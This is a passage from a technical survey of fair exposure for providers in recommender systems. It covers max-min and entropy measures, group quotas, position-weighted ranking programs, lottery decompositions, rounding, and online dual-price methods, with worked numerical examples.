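The objective can include a weighted sum of provider exposures, sorted from lowest to highest, with larger weights on lower exposures. Putting all the weight on the lowest exposure gives the max-min term. For three providers, weights of 5, 3 and 1 reward a lower Gini coefficient, since total exposure is fixed. The method that linearises the lowest exposure also works for the sum of the r lowest, but doing this for every r takes about n² extra variables for n providers, which is too many for a large catalogue. As with the max-min term, the solution moves in jumps as the weight on the sum changes.

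Xu and colleagues' 2023 paper made an early comparison of max-min with a logarithmic rule, which maximises Σ_j log(1 + e_j / γ_j). They call the logarithmic rule proportion fairness, but it does not depend on relevance. They used 5% of a Yelp review dataset, with 844 users, 813 businesses and ten cities as the providers, and weighted all providers equally under both rules. With fairness weights λ of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, the bottom 60% of providers (six cities) gained 18.8%, 19.0% and 12.6% in exposure under max-min, and 10.1%, 16.3% and 9.6% under the logarithmic rule. Both sets of gains are smallest at the highest weight, so each figure may be the gain over the previous setting. When only fairness counted, both rules produced equal exposure.

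The result supports max-min for helping the providers with the least traffic, but the comparison was uneven. With the chosen weights, e_j / γ_j is a provider's share of all slots. The slope of log(1 + share) falls from 1 to 0.5 as the share goes from 0 to 1, so a showing for a provider with no traffic counted at most twice as much as one for a provider with all of it. A plain log e_j would have favoured the providers with the least traffic far more strongly. The two rules also put their fairness terms on different scales, so users don't sacrifice the same amount at the same λ.

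### How the measure changes the verdict

Even after a platform has chosen a rule, the measure it uses to check the outcome can favour a different method. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, show this with the generalised entropy index, a family of inequality measures from welfare economics. With μ for the mean exposure, it is:

GE(α) = 1 / (n α (α − 1)) · Σ_j [ (e_j / μ)^α − 1 ]

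for any α except 0 and 1, which have logarithmic versions. A low α makes the index sensitive to providers with very little exposure, and a high α makes it sensitive to those with a great deal.

The 75/20/5/0 and 85/5/5/5 splits of 100 slots, which tied on the Gini coefficient, show the effect of α. At α = 0.5 the index is 0.93 for the first split and 0.81 for the second, so the second looks fairer because it gives every provider something. At α = 2 the values are 0.71 and 0.96, so the first looks fairer because its largest provider gets less.

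Li and colleagues found the same reversals in real data. They ran eight fairness methods on three datasets and two underlying recommenders, tuning each method to keep about 90% of the recommender's accuracy. With one of the recommenders on BeerAdvocate, a set of beer reviews in which breweries are the providers, FairRec spread exposure more evenly than ElasticRank by the Gini coefficient (0.666 against 0.683) but less evenly by Shannon entropy. By the generalised entropy index, FairRec was more even at α = 0 (0.89 against 1.22) and ElasticRank was more even at α = 2 (1.56 against 1.95). FairRec suits a platform that worries about breweries with no audience, and ElasticRank one that worries about a few dominant breweries.

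Some reversals in which method looks fairer have no ethical basis. At α = 0 the index is infinite if any provider has no exposure, so Li and colleagues add a tiny constant to every provider's exposure before computing it. On data from the games shop Steam, a method called FOCF looked fairer than Xu and colleagues' P-MMF when the constant was a trillionth of the mean exposure, but less fair when it was a billionth. Li and colleagues recommend reporting the constant and the number of providers with no exposure, and the index seems hard to interpret without them.

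### Quotas for groups

A group quota guarantees exposure to a set of providers G as a whole:

Σ_{j in G} e_j ≥ Q_G

A group floor adds one linear constraint per group. It directs help to the providers the platform considers disadvantaged and lets the solver choose which of them to show, so it loses fewer matches than individual floors that add up to the same total. It can also be met when there are more providers than slots, as in the film data, where no individual floor could work.

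That freedom also means a quota can fail to help the providers it is meant for. Add a fourth provider, D, to the six-user example, with a match probability of 0.05 for every user, and set a quota of 3 for B, C and D together. The program gives B two slots and C one. The group's traffic rises from zero to half of the total, but D still gets none. Even a quota of all six slots would leave D with nothing, because every user has a better match with B or C.

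This happens because, in a linear program, a quota works like adding the same bonus to every member's scores. In this example, a bonus of 0.25 is enough for the group to win u3, u4 and u5. The bonus never changes the order among members, so the slots go to those who were already closest to winning them. Outside the group, it first displaces providers who barely held their places, and these may be small too.

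Experiments have found this pattern. *Fairness for All* (Pellegrini, Faraco and Deldjoo, 2023) reproduced a widely used re-ranking method that balances groups of items. The groups were the most popular 20% of items and the remaining 80%, so the results concern items, not providers. On Amazon beauty products with one recommender, the method cut the gap between the groups from 46.18 to 22.56 and reduced accuracy by 7%. The average novelty of the recommended items within the groups, a score that is higher for lesser-known items, fell from 0.74 to 0.29. It fell from 0.72 to 0.16 in the popular group and from 0.76 to 0.43 in the unpopular one. This is what one would expect if the lesser-known members of the popular group lost places to the best-known members of the unpopular group.

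Their remedy multiplies each item's score by its novelty, raised to a power that controls the strength. This doesn't make the program harder to solve, because novelty is fixed for each item. The mildest version narrowed the gap between groups to 6.42, left accuracy almost the same as before any re-ranking, and brought novelty back up to 0.42. The strongest raised novelty to 0.88 but cut accuracy by 42%. Novelty is an imperfect stand-in for fairness, though, because a system could score well on it by showing everyone the same few obscure items.

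Li and Hong (2026), in *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, measured the problem directly by calculating the Gini coefficient within each group, for providers instead of items. On another set of Amazon beauty products, most of the existing methods they tested moved traffic towards smaller providers as a group but distributed it less equally within the groups, which they call "pseudo-fairness". Their own method trains a small add-on to the recommender with separate penalties for inequality between and within groups, and it had the lowest within-group inequality of the methods they compared. The penalties are logarithmic, so this is not a linear program.

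A linear program can provide much of the same protection by combining a group quota with a floor for each member, set at some fraction of the group's average. In the example with D, a quota of 3 for three members means an average of 1, so a fraction of one half sets the floor at half a slot. D then gets half a slot, and expected matches fall from 4.0 to 3.825.

Li and Hong split providers by past exposure into a top 20%, a middle 60% and a bottom 20%, and aimed to give each group a third of the traffic. At that target, the average provider in the middle gets only a third as much traffic as the average provider at the top or the bottom. Quotas proportional to group size, which their method also allows, avoid this.

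### Who counts as marginalised

"Marginalised" usually suggests a social group, such as women musicians or sellers from a poor region. Public research datasets rarely record such groups, so researchers tend to define the disadvantaged group by a numerical measure and choose the cutoff themselves. Pellegrini and colleagues use popularity, Li and Hong use past exposure, and Li and colleagues use either catalogue size or past interactions per item. A provider who does well enough on the chosen measure leaves the group and loses the help given to it, while a popular artist from a minority never counts as disadvantaged.

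The choice of groups can determine whether there seems to be a gap between them. The generalised entropy index splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. When Li and colleagues grouped Steam game publishers by catalogue size, most of the inequality was within the groups, but the gap between groups accounted for much more of it when they grouped the publishers by past interactions per item. A platform that reported only the first grouping could say that small publishers get roughly their fair share.

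Researchers can also merge providers before grouping them. Li and colleagues combined all providers with fewer than ten items into one artificial provider. On BeerAdvocate, this merged 614 breweries, about half of the total. They acknowledge that this may hide disparities among small providers.

None of these studies asked providers which group they belonged to or whether the groups made sense to them. On a live platform the company usually chooses the groups, since it has the data and writes the constraint. If the groups are social, the company has to rely on what providers declare or guess from their names and pictures, and a wrong guess can exclude people the quota is for. Groups also overlap. A linear program can count one provider towards several quotas, but it could meet a quota for women and another for independent artists without showing any women who are independent artists. To prevent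 that, someone has to think of the combination and give it its own quota.

Usunier and colleagues propose that each item should get similar exposure in different user groups, so that a job advert, for example, reaches men and women in similar proportions. This protects potential applicants more than the employer. A quota of exposure for the employer doesn't ensure this, because the advert can fill the quota while reaching only one sex.

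### Equal matches and stated needs

Most providers want exposure for what it leads to, such as sales, sign-ups or subscribers. Equal exposure doesn't produce equal results. In the six-user example, equal traffic gives A 1.7 expected matches, B 1.1 and C 0.9. The equal-matches rule requires this instead:

Σ_i w_ij x_ij = M for every provider j

where the program makes M as large as possible. Each provider then gets 1.04 expected matches, and the total falls to 3.11. To achieve this, the program gives C more than twice as many slots as A. It shows C to u3 about two times in three, although u3 is far more likely to match with B. Only C does better than under equal traffic, and it gains just 0.14 of a match, while A and B together lose 0.73.

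Requiring equal matches makes sense if a provider's income matters more than its visibility, but it gives the most traffic to the providers that are worst at turning it into matches. It also relies more on the model than an exposure floor does, because the scores determine how much traffic each provider gets as well as which users see it. If the model underrates C, the rule gives C too many slots, whereas proportional exposure would give it too few. VolunteerMatch's measure of equity avoids the extremes by counting only whether a provider got any match.

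Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, let providers want different things. A new brand may want people to see its products, while an established one may care only about sales. Leaving out the effect of position in a list, their measure of what provider j gains is:

G_j = Σ_i x_ij (a_j + b_j w_ij)

where a_j is the value to the provider of one showing and b_j is the value of one sale. Each provider also has a target y_j, and an allocation is fair if G_j / y_j is the same for everyone. This definition includes exposure in proportion to relevance as a special case, with a_j = 1, b_j = 0 and relevance as the target.

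Tu and colleagues maximise usefulness to users minus a penalty on the squared differences between providers. If the allocations can be probabilities, this problem is convex, because each square is the square of a weighted sum and is subtracted from a linear objective. They call the objective non-convex because of the squares, which is incorrect in this case. The difficulty is instead in choosing whole ranked lists. The fairness condition is linear because the targets are fixed numbers, so a linear program could impose it exactly.

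The experiments used Amazon, Google and beer-review data. None of these sources records what providers want, so the values and targets were drawn at random. The method matched each provider's mix of sales and exposure to its preferences much better than the alternatives did, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.85, against 0.32 at most for older methods adapted to the same goal. The results show that an algorithm can follow stated preferences, but not how much providers' needs really differ or whether providers would report them honestly.

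An allocation also passes this test if every provider gets only a tenth of its target, because the ratios are equal and the penalty is zero. Setting a separate floor at each provider's target would prevent this, provided the targets don't add up to more than the platform can deliver. The last row of the table sets such floors, giving B two showings and C 0.6 expected matches. Both reach their targets, and the total is 4.0, compared with 3.7 under equal traffic.

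It is difficult to get honest targets from providers because a higher target brings them more traffic. If C asks for 0.9 matches instead of 0.6, the program has to show it to u6 as well, and the total drops to 3.7. Tu and colleagues suggest that platforms and providers should negotiate the targets. Two possible aims they mention are protecting the revenue of disadvantaged providers and giving higher returns to merchants who pay more for promotion. If the targets served the second aim, the platform would be using the same constraint to sell exposure.

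## From probabilities to the list a user sees

The basic program can return an answer such as "show B to u5 with probability one half", and it counts all of a user's slots as equally visible. But a user sees one definite list, and the top items get most of the attention. A platform therefore has to weight exposure by position and then turn the probabilities into lists. Both steps affect how much attention a provider with a guaranteed share gets.

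### Adding position to the program

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, weight each place in a list by the share of users who look at it. They make the assumption, common in search research, that this share is proportional to 1/log(1 + r), where r is the rank. If the first place has a weight of 1, the second has 0.63, the third 0.5 and the tenth 0.29.

One of their examples is a site that shows employers six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts the women in the bottom three places, where they get 45% less exposure than the men, although their average score is only 0.03 lower. (The paper puts the gap at 30%, which doesn't fit its own weights.)

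To control this, the program needs a variable for each combination of provider and rank. Let p_jr be the probability that provider j sits at rank r, v_r the weight of that rank, and w_j the probability that a user who looks at provider j responds. The program for ranking N providers is:

Maximise Σ_j Σ_r w_j v_r p_jr, subject to

Σ_r p_jr = 1 for every provider j

Σ_j p_jr = 1 for every rank r

0 ≤ p_jr ≤ 1 for every provider j and rank r

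Σ_j Σ_r f_j g_r p_jr = h

The probabilities form a table with a row for each provider and a column for each rank. The second and third lines make every row and column add up to 1, so the list includes every provider and fills every rank. A provider's exposure is Σ_r v_r p_jr, a weighted sum of its row, so the problem is still a linear program.

The last line is the fairness constraint, and the platform chooses f, g and h to express its rule. To give two groups equal average exposure, it sets f_j to 1 divided by the group's size for members of one group and −1 divided by the group's size for members of the other, g_r to v_r, and h to 0. Also dividing each f_j by the group's average relevance makes exposure proportional to relevance, and multiplying f_j by w_j makes the rule apply to clicks instead of exposure. The platform can also set an exposure floor by replacing "equal to h" with "at least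 L".

Singh and Joachims solved the program for the job applicants, whose scores were almost the same, and required equal average exposure for men and women. This requirement lowered the position-weighted relevance of the list from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or by 0.4%. The best plan puts one man and one woman in each pair of neighbouring places, and a coin toss can settle which sex goes first. They point out that the same plan would be best even if the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, because the equal-exposure rule ignores relevance. The weighted relevance would then fall by about 21%.

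This program ranks one set of providers for everyone who makes the same request. A recommender that personalises its lists needs a separate table of probabilities for each user, and the floors apply to exposure summed across all the tables.

### Turning the probabilities into a lottery

Here is a smaller case. Suppose all users look at the first place in a list of three, 60% look at the second and 40% at the third. A, B and C have match probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 among users who look at them. Sorting by relevance gives 0.86 expected matches per list and leaves C with an exposure of 0.4. With a floor of 0.6 for every provider, no single ranking is good enough, since whoever comes last gets 0.4. The best total is 0.82, and this is one solution that reaches it:

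| Provider | First place | Second place | Third place | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.6 |

If the platform drew a provider for each place separately, it might put A in both of the first two places. The Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition avoids this by splitting the table into complete rankings, each with its own probability.

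The procedure can start with any ranking whose three entries in the table are all above zero, such as A, C, B. Its entries are 1/2 for A in first place, 1/2 for C in second and 2/3 for B in third. The ranking gets a probability equal to the smallest entry, 1/2. Subtracting 1/2 from each entry leaves A with 1/2 in second place, B with 1/3 in first and 1/6 in third, and C with 1/6 in first and 1/3 in third. The ranking B, A, C fits what remains and gets a probability of 1/3, its smallest entry. Subtracting 1/3 from its entries leaves each provider with a single entry of 1/6, so the last ranking is C, A, B, with a probability of 1/6.

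| Ranking | Probability | Exposure of A | Exposure of B | Exposure of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 1/2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B, A, C | 1/3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C, A, B | 1/6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The method can always find another ranking until the matrix is all zeros, because every row and column of the remaining matrix still has the same sum after each step. The rows of any two providers together hold twice that sum, which is more than one column can hold, so the two providers have nonzero entries in at least two positions. In the same way, any larger group of providers has nonzero entries in at least as many positions as it has providers, so each provider can be given its own position. Each step also turns at least one more entry into zero, so the process ends.

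Singh and Joachims cite a theorem that (N − 1)² + 1 rankings are always enough. An N-by-N table has only (N − 1)² free entries, since the row and column sums fix the rest, and a mixture in a space of d dimensions needs at most d + 1 components. The limit is 5 rankings for three providers, 82 for ten and 9,802 for a hundred. The number can be much smaller when there are few fairness constraints; with one constraint, some best solution mixes at most two rankings.

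*Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (Kletti, Renders and Loiseau, 2022) reduces the limit to N by working with exposures directly. Providers care about their exposure, and several tables can produce the same exposures. In the example, B and C could each get first place a quarter of the time, second place a quarter of the time and third place half the time. The exposures would still be 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, but this table takes four rankings instead of three.

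The exposures that lotteries can achieve form a solid shape with one ranking at each corner. The method starts at a corner and draws a line through the target to the surface of the shape. It then repeats this on the face where the line ends, which has one dimension fewer, until it reaches a corner.

This is also much faster. On a laptop, the standard decomposition took about 70 seconds for 100 items. For queries from a web-search dataset, solving the linear program took 2.1 seconds on average and decomposing the answer took 29 seconds, while the new decomposition took 0.5 seconds. The method assumes that exposure depends only on rank. *Pareto-Optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Rankings with a DBN Exposure Model* (2022) adapts it to a model in which the items higher up also affect how much attention an item gets.

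### Fair on average

The lottery meets the floor on average, but no single ranking in it does. B is last in two lists out of three, and its exposure averages 0.6 only because it is first in the third. B's average exposure is typically about 15% off its target after ten draws and about 1.5% off after a thousand. Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022) therefore consider lotteries most useful for queries that many people repeat (*Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*).

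Singh and Joachims recommend choosing the ranking with a hash of the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same list. This is sensible for users, but a hundred repeats by the same person then count as a single draw from the ranking probabilities, so the number of people matters more than the number of visits.

A fixed rotation of lists can replace the random draw. Kletti and colleagues point out that ten coin tosses give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time, whereas alternating heads and tails always does. In the example, repeating the cycle ACB, BAC, ACB, CAB, ACB, BAC gives every provider its exact target exposure after six lists. In their experiments, rotations approached the target exposures faster than random draws did.

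A rota doesn't help if there is only one decision to make. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, discuss two equally promising candidates for one job. A coin toss gives both the same chance, but only one gets the job. An outsider would also find it hard to check that anyone tossed a coin, but could use statistics to check whether a shop has randomised thousands of listings. Singh and his colleagues still think a toss is fairer than an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a grade average of 3.91 to one of 3.90.

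They also argue for randomising because relevance scores are uncertain, a reason separate from spreading traffic. If the evidence gives A a 60% chance of being better than B, a fair system should put A first about 60% of the time. Their linear program requires a provider's chance of appearing in the top r places to be at least a set fraction of its chance of belonging there. The Birkhoff–von Neumann method again turns the solution into a lottery.

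### Short lists and uncertain attention

Most recommendation lists have room for only a few of the candidates. With k places for N providers, each column of the table still adds up to 1, but a row can add up to less because a provider may not appear. Heuss and colleagues prove that any such table can also be split into complete lists of k. Their algorithm adds one column for "not shown", which is much faster than extending the table to N places.

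If the order of the slots doesn't matter, a simpler method is enough. Suppose a user has two slots, and the program shows A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The system lays stretches of these lengths end to end on a line of length 2. It then picks a uniformly random point in the first half and shows the provider there and the one 1 further along. The two providers are always different because no stretch is longer than 1. Each provider also appears with the right probability.

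All of this assumes that the platform knows how much attention each position in the list gets. Earlier research found that an item that stands out in a list, such as a paper with far more citations than its neighbours, draws more attention than its rank predicts. Heuss and colleagues therefore treat the exposure in lists with such an item as unknown and try to avoid showing those lists.

Most tables can be split into ranked lists in many ways, and the FELIX method makes use of this. It keeps the lists without an outlier, adds the others back together into a smaller table, and splits that table again to look for better combinations. On academic search queries from 2020, with ten papers per list, 20 rounds of this reduced the share of lists with an outlier from 39% to 20%. Search quality and fairness, as measured by rank alone, stayed the same.

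This is a useful gain with no loss in relevance, but a fifth of the lists still had an outlier, and the experiment assumed the effect on attention instead of measuring it. FELIX also has little to reshuffle when the mixture contains few rankings, as when a constraint on two groups leads to only two.

### When the answer comes out in whole numbers

A platform that shows each user a personalised set of items may not need a lottery. If the floors are whole numbers, the basic program without position weights has an optimal solution in which every allocation is 0 or 1, as in the six-user example.

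To see why, suppose a best plan shows both u1 and u2 either A or B, with probability one half each. Moving a little of u1's probability from B to A, and the same amount of u2's from A to B, keeps both users' slots full and leaves the exposure of A and B unchanged. This shift can't add matches, because the original plan was already a best one, and it can't lose them, because then the opposite shift would add them. The number of matches therefore stays the same, and the platform can keep shifting until u1 sees only A and u2 only B.

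Longer chains of split allocations work the same way. A user with a whole number of slots can't have just one split allocation, and neither can a provider whose exposure is exactly at a whole-number floor. The chain therefore either closes into a loop or ends at providers whose exposure is above their floors, and in both cases we can shift allocation along it.

Koutsopoulos and Halkidi, in *Optimization of Multi-Stakeholder Recommender Systems for Diversity and Coverage*, prove a result of this kind for a system that must show each provider's items a fixed total number of times, which they call coverage. They write the constraints as a matrix and show that it is totally unimodular, meaning that every square submatrix has a determinant of 0, 1 or −1. Solving the equations then only requires dividing by 1 or −1, so whole-number limits lead to whole-number answers.

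Their version drops the rule that a user sees an item at most once, so the solution may recommend the same film to someone twice. They repair this by swapping in other films from the same provider. The repair isn't necessary, because limiting each user to one showing of each item preserves total unimodularity, and the program can include that limit from the start.

### What breaks the whole-number result

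The result depends on each allocation counting fully towards one user's slots and one provider's total. It still holds with group quotas if no provider belongs to more than one group, because each group's total is then a sum of provider totals, but it can fail when groups overlap.

Suppose women, independent artists and regional artists each have a quota of one showing. A is a woman and independent, B is independent and regional, and C is a woman and regional. Three users have one slot each, and every user has a match probability of 0.3 with A, B and C and 0.5 with a fourth artist, D. The linear program gives A, B and C half a showing each, which meets all three quotas with 1.5 slots, and gives D the other 1.5, for 1.2 expected matches. A whole-number plan needs two slots to meet the quotas and yields 1.1. A random draw from the linear program's answer will sometimes show only one of A, B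 and C, which leaves one group with no showings.

Other useful constraints cause the same problem. A minimum on total sales value multiplies each allocation by a price, and a minimum on position-weighted exposure multiplies it by a position weight such as 0.63. Constraints on fairness between groups of users link allocations that the basic program treats separately.

Koutsopoulos and Halkidi add a diversity constraint that requires each provider's items to reach users with different tastes. The constraint multiplies the allocations of pairs of users, so it isn't linear, and the problem becomes NP-hard. They tested it on film ratings from 671 users, with films assigned to providers at random. An exact solver still found whole-number plans with average ratings very close to the upper limit from the fractional version. Their faster method, which starts from the linear program's solution and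 swaps items, did reasonably well when the diversity requirement was moderate.

Cembrano, Moraga and Verdugo (2025), in *Near-feasible Fair Allocations in Two-sided Markets*, study markets in which recipients belong to groups along several dimensions, such as age and ethnicity. A whole-number allocation that satisfies every constraint may not exist, but they prove that a fractional allocation can always be rounded to one that breaks each constraint by only a small amount.

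If each person receives one item and there are two dimensions, one version of the guarantee keeps every item's total within five of its fractional value. Each group's total benefit changes by less than five times the most any one member could get. These limits don't grow with the number of people. An error of four showings would hardly matter to a provider with a floor of 500, but a provider with a floor of 4 could end up with none.

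### How much rounding loses in practice

Seputis and colleagues compared rounding with an exact whole-number solver on 500 users and 500 producers from Amazon review data. Each user had 10 or 25 slots, and each producer had to get at least half the highest achievable minimum number of showings, which is five when users have ten slots. The objective was to limit the loss of relevance in the worst-off 5% of user groups. With 18 groups in the data, this means protecting the single worst-off group, so the whole-number result doesn't apply.

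Three rounding methods turned the linear program's solution into lists. Thresholding shows a producer to a user if the allocation is at least 0.5, and top-k selection shows each user the k producers with the largest allocations. Random rounding tosses a weighted coin for each allocation separately. All three matched the exact solver's average user utility to two decimal places, at 0.95 with 10 slots and 0.94 with 25. Thresholding and top-k selection broke no constraints. Random rounding gave about 1% of users too few items at both list lengths, and another 1% too many with 10 slots. With 25 slots, it also left about 1% of producers below their floors.

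The low error rate of random rounding suggests that the linear program's solution was already nearly all zeros and ones. A user with two allocations of one half would get the wrong number of items half the time, so only a few percent of users can have had such splits. The same rounding did worse on the output of a gradient-based solver. With 10 slots, it left 7% of producers below their floors.

Thresholding and top-k selection could do worse on other data. Thresholding shows nothing to a user with one slot and three allocations of one third. Top-k selection always fills the slots, but it can leave a provider below its exposure floor if that exposure is spread over many probabilities too small to be selected. The linear program limits how often this happens. With one slot per user, at least one optimal solution has at most two split allocations per provider on average, so rounding typically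 changes a provider's total by only about one showing.

The order of the items may be a larger risk, because these floors don't account for it. If the platform sorts each list by match probability, the providers included because of a floor will tend to be at the bottom. With Singh and Joachims's weights, ten showings in tenth place give about as much exposure as three in first.

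## Solving the program on live traffic

A platform with 100 million users and a million providers has 100 trillion user-provider pairs, too many to solve the program every time someone opens the app. A daily exposure floor also covers visits later in the day, and the platform doesn't know who will make them. Dual prices offer a way around both problems, because at each visit the platform only has to add each provider's price to its match score and sort the results.

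### A price for each floor

Give each provider j a price p_j of zero or more, and take any allocation that meets the floors. Each provider's exposure minus its floor is then zero or more, so adding p_j times that surplus for every provider can't lower the total:

Σ_i Σ_j w_ij x_ij ≤ Σ_i Σ_j w_ij x_ij + Σ_j p_j (Σ_i x_ij − L)

Collecting the x_ij terms turns the right-hand side into:

Σ_i Σ_j (w_ij + p_j) x_ij − L Σ_j p_j

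Because the floors are now part of the objective, no constraint links one user to another. The expression is largest when each user sees the k providers with the highest w_ij + p_j. This maximum is an upper bound on the expected matches of any allocation that meets the floors.

Different prices give different limits. Strong duality, a theorem of linear programming, guarantees that the lowest limit equals the best achievable total. The dual problem is to find the prices that produce this limit, and it has only one unknown per provider. With 10,000 users and 10,000 providers, that means solving for 10,000 prices instead of 100 million allocations.

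In the six-user example with a floor of 1.5, the best prices are 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C. Adding them to the match probabilities gives these scores:

| User | A | B (+0.2) | C (+0.3) | Sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | **0.9** | 0.4 | 0.4 | A |
| u2 | **0.8** | 0.7 | 0.4 | A |
| u3 | 0.8 | **0.9** | 0.5 | B |
| u4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | **0.9** | C |
| u5 | **0.6** | **0.6** | 0.4 | A or B |
| u6 | **0.6** | 0.3 | **0.6** | A or C |

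The highest scores add up to 4.7. Subtracting the floor times the sum of the prices, 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, leaves 3.95, the number of matches in the best plan. Other prices give higher limits, such as 4.4 with no prices, 4.1 with 0.1 for both B and C, and 4.05 with 0.3 for B and 0.4 for C.

B's dual value is the loss from showing B to u5 instead of A, and C's is the loss from showing C to u6 instead of A. A's dual value is zero because A gets three showings, twice its floor.

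The prices also determine the order of a ranked list. If the floors apply to position-weighted exposure, each position multiplies the match probability w_ij and the price p_j by the same weight, so the best list ranks providers by w_ij + p_j, highest first. Providers that depend on a floor then no longer end up at the bottom.

Prices don't break ties, though. If the server always showed A to u5 and u6, B and C would get one showing each instead of 1.5. A large platform needs to split at most about one user between providers per binding floor, so ties matter mainly to providers with very small floors.

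### Updating the prices one user at a time

Calculating the best prices requires knowing all of the day's users in advance. An online method estimates the prices as users arrive:

1. Start with some prices, either zero or yesterday's.
2. When a user arrives, add each provider's price to its match probability and show the k highest.
3. Compare what each provider got with what it was due, which is its floor divided by the expected number of users.
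4. Raise the price of every provider that got less than it was due, and lower the price of every provider that got more.

As a formula, with η for the size of the adjustment and i for the user who has just arrived:

p_j ← max(0, p_j + η (L/m − x_ij))

In the example, a floor of 1.5 over six users makes 0.25 of a showing due per user. With η = 0.4, a provider's price rises by 0.1 when a user doesn't see it and falls by 0.3, but not below zero, when a user does. Starting from zero, the day goes like this:

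| User | Scores with prices, A/B/C | Sees | New prices, A/B/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0.9 / 0.2 / 0.1 | A | 0 / 0.1 / 0.1 |
| u2 | 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.2 | A | 0 / 0.2 / 0.2 |
| u3 | 0.8 / 0.9 / 0.4 | B | 0.1 / 0 / 0.3 |
| u4 | 0.8 / 0.3 / 0.9 | C | 0.2 / 0.1 / 0 |
| u5 | 0.8 / 0.5 / 0.1 | A | 0 / 0.2 / 0.1 |
| u6 | 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.4 | A | 0 / 0.3 / 0.2 |

The method finds the two best users to move, u3 and u4, without information about who will come next. It yields 4.2 expected matches, but B and C each finish half a showing short. Their prices are above zero at the end of the day, so B and C start the next day with an advantage if the platform keeps those prices.

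Each update raises a provider's price by at least η times what the provider missed on that visit, so its total shortfall can't exceed its final price divided by η. For C, that limit is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, which equals its actual shortfall.

Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*, analyse a general version of this method for problems such as selling hotel rooms or spending advertisers' budgets. Their constraints are caps instead of floors, so a price lowers a score and rises when spending runs ahead of schedule. They measure regret, the gap between what the method earns and what it could have earned with perfect hindsight. When requests come from the same unknown distribution, regret grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of requests, so the loss per request shrinks as traffic grows. No method can achieve a slower growth rate in general.

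An older approach, which Balseiro and colleagues trace to Devanur and Hayes in 2009, solves a linear program on the first part of the traffic and applies the resulting prices to the rest. Its regret grows as T^(2/3). For a million requests, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T, before multiplying by constants that depend on the problem.

### Where online prices go wrong

The first users see recommendations based on poor prices. Suppose η is 0.2 in the example and the users arrive in the order u3, u4, u5, u6, u1, u2. The prices rise too slowly to change any decision, so all six users see A, and B and C get nothing.

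A larger η fixes this but makes the prices swing, so users see B or C because its turn has come rather than because it is a good match. The usual compromise is to set η proportional to 1/√T, which keeps both the lost matches and the missed exposure proportional to √T.

That guarantee is weak for small providers. With a million users, an η of 0.001 and a provider that needs a price of 0.3 to be shown to anyone, the shortfall can reach 0.3 / 0.001 = 300 showings. If the provider's floor is 10,000, it falls at most 3% short. If the floor is 200, the price rises by only 0.0000002 per user and reaches 0.2 at the end of the period, so the provider gets no showings. The platform can avoid this by starting from prices it has already solved for, or by using a larger η for providers with small floors.

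Traffic that changes over time causes a different kind of error. Suppose C's fans all arrive in the evening. C's price rises during the day until the system shows C to people who like it less. By evening C is on schedule, and its price is low when its fans arrive. Balseiro and colleagues prove that regret still grows only as √T when traffic follows regular seasonal patterns. When an adversary chooses the requests, the method can guarantee only a fixed fraction of the best total, and that fraction depends on how scarce the resources are. Real traffic is presumably somewhere in between, with occasional news events that look adversarial.

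The right η also depends on the match probabilities. If every probability in the example were ten times smaller, the right prices would be ten times smaller, and an η of 0.4 would be far too large. In *The Attention Market*, Xu, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared online fair re-ranking methods in more than 20 settings, using seven datasets and three underlying recommenders. They tuned the fairness trade-off more than 50 times in each setting, and the ranking of the methods still varied between settings.

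They describe the prices as those of a market for attention, in which users "buy" less of a provider as its price goes up. A price lowers a score, so a provider the system wants to help has a low price. They found that the entropy and skew of the scores, roughly how spread out and how lopsided they are, correlate strongly with the step size that works best. Their method, ManifoldRank, uses these statistics to set the step size, which removes some of the tuning that each new dataset would otherwise require. It beat the existing methods on all seven datasets.

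### Keeping prices between solves

LinkedIn's recommendations often match people with people, such as recruiters with job candidates. The person searching is the user, and the members in the results are the providers. *A Framework for Fairness in Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Basu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2020) extends Singh and Joachims's ranking program to this setting. The extended version keeps a running tally of the benefit each member has had from appearing in results, giving older sessions less weight. This tally is already fixed when the next user arrives, so the constraint stays linear.

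The constraint requires two groups' average tallies to change by equal amounts from one session to the next, so it preserves any existing gap. Closing the gap takes a different target on the right-hand side, which the framework allows.

Solving even a small linear program on every visit is too slow for a busy feed. Basu and colleagues therefore solve it in advance for each member, using that member's recent sessions, and keep only the dual variables, one for each fairness constraint and one for each slot. The server uses them to adjust the scores of later candidates, including ones that were not in the program.

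They also add a small penalty on the squares of the allocations, known as a ridge term, which solves the problem of ties:

Maximise Σ_i Σ_j w_ij x_ij − (γ/2) Σ_i Σ_j x_ij²

(The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign, but its solution formula requires a minus.) Each user's allocation now changes gradually with the prices. When two providers compete for one slot, their probabilities differ by their score difference divided by γ, up to 1. With γ = 0.1 and the same prices as before, u5 and u6 in the example split evenly, and B and C get exactly 1.5 showings each. If B's price rose from 0.2 to 0.21, u5's chance of seeing B would rise from 50% to 55%. Without the ridge term, u5 would switch to B completely.

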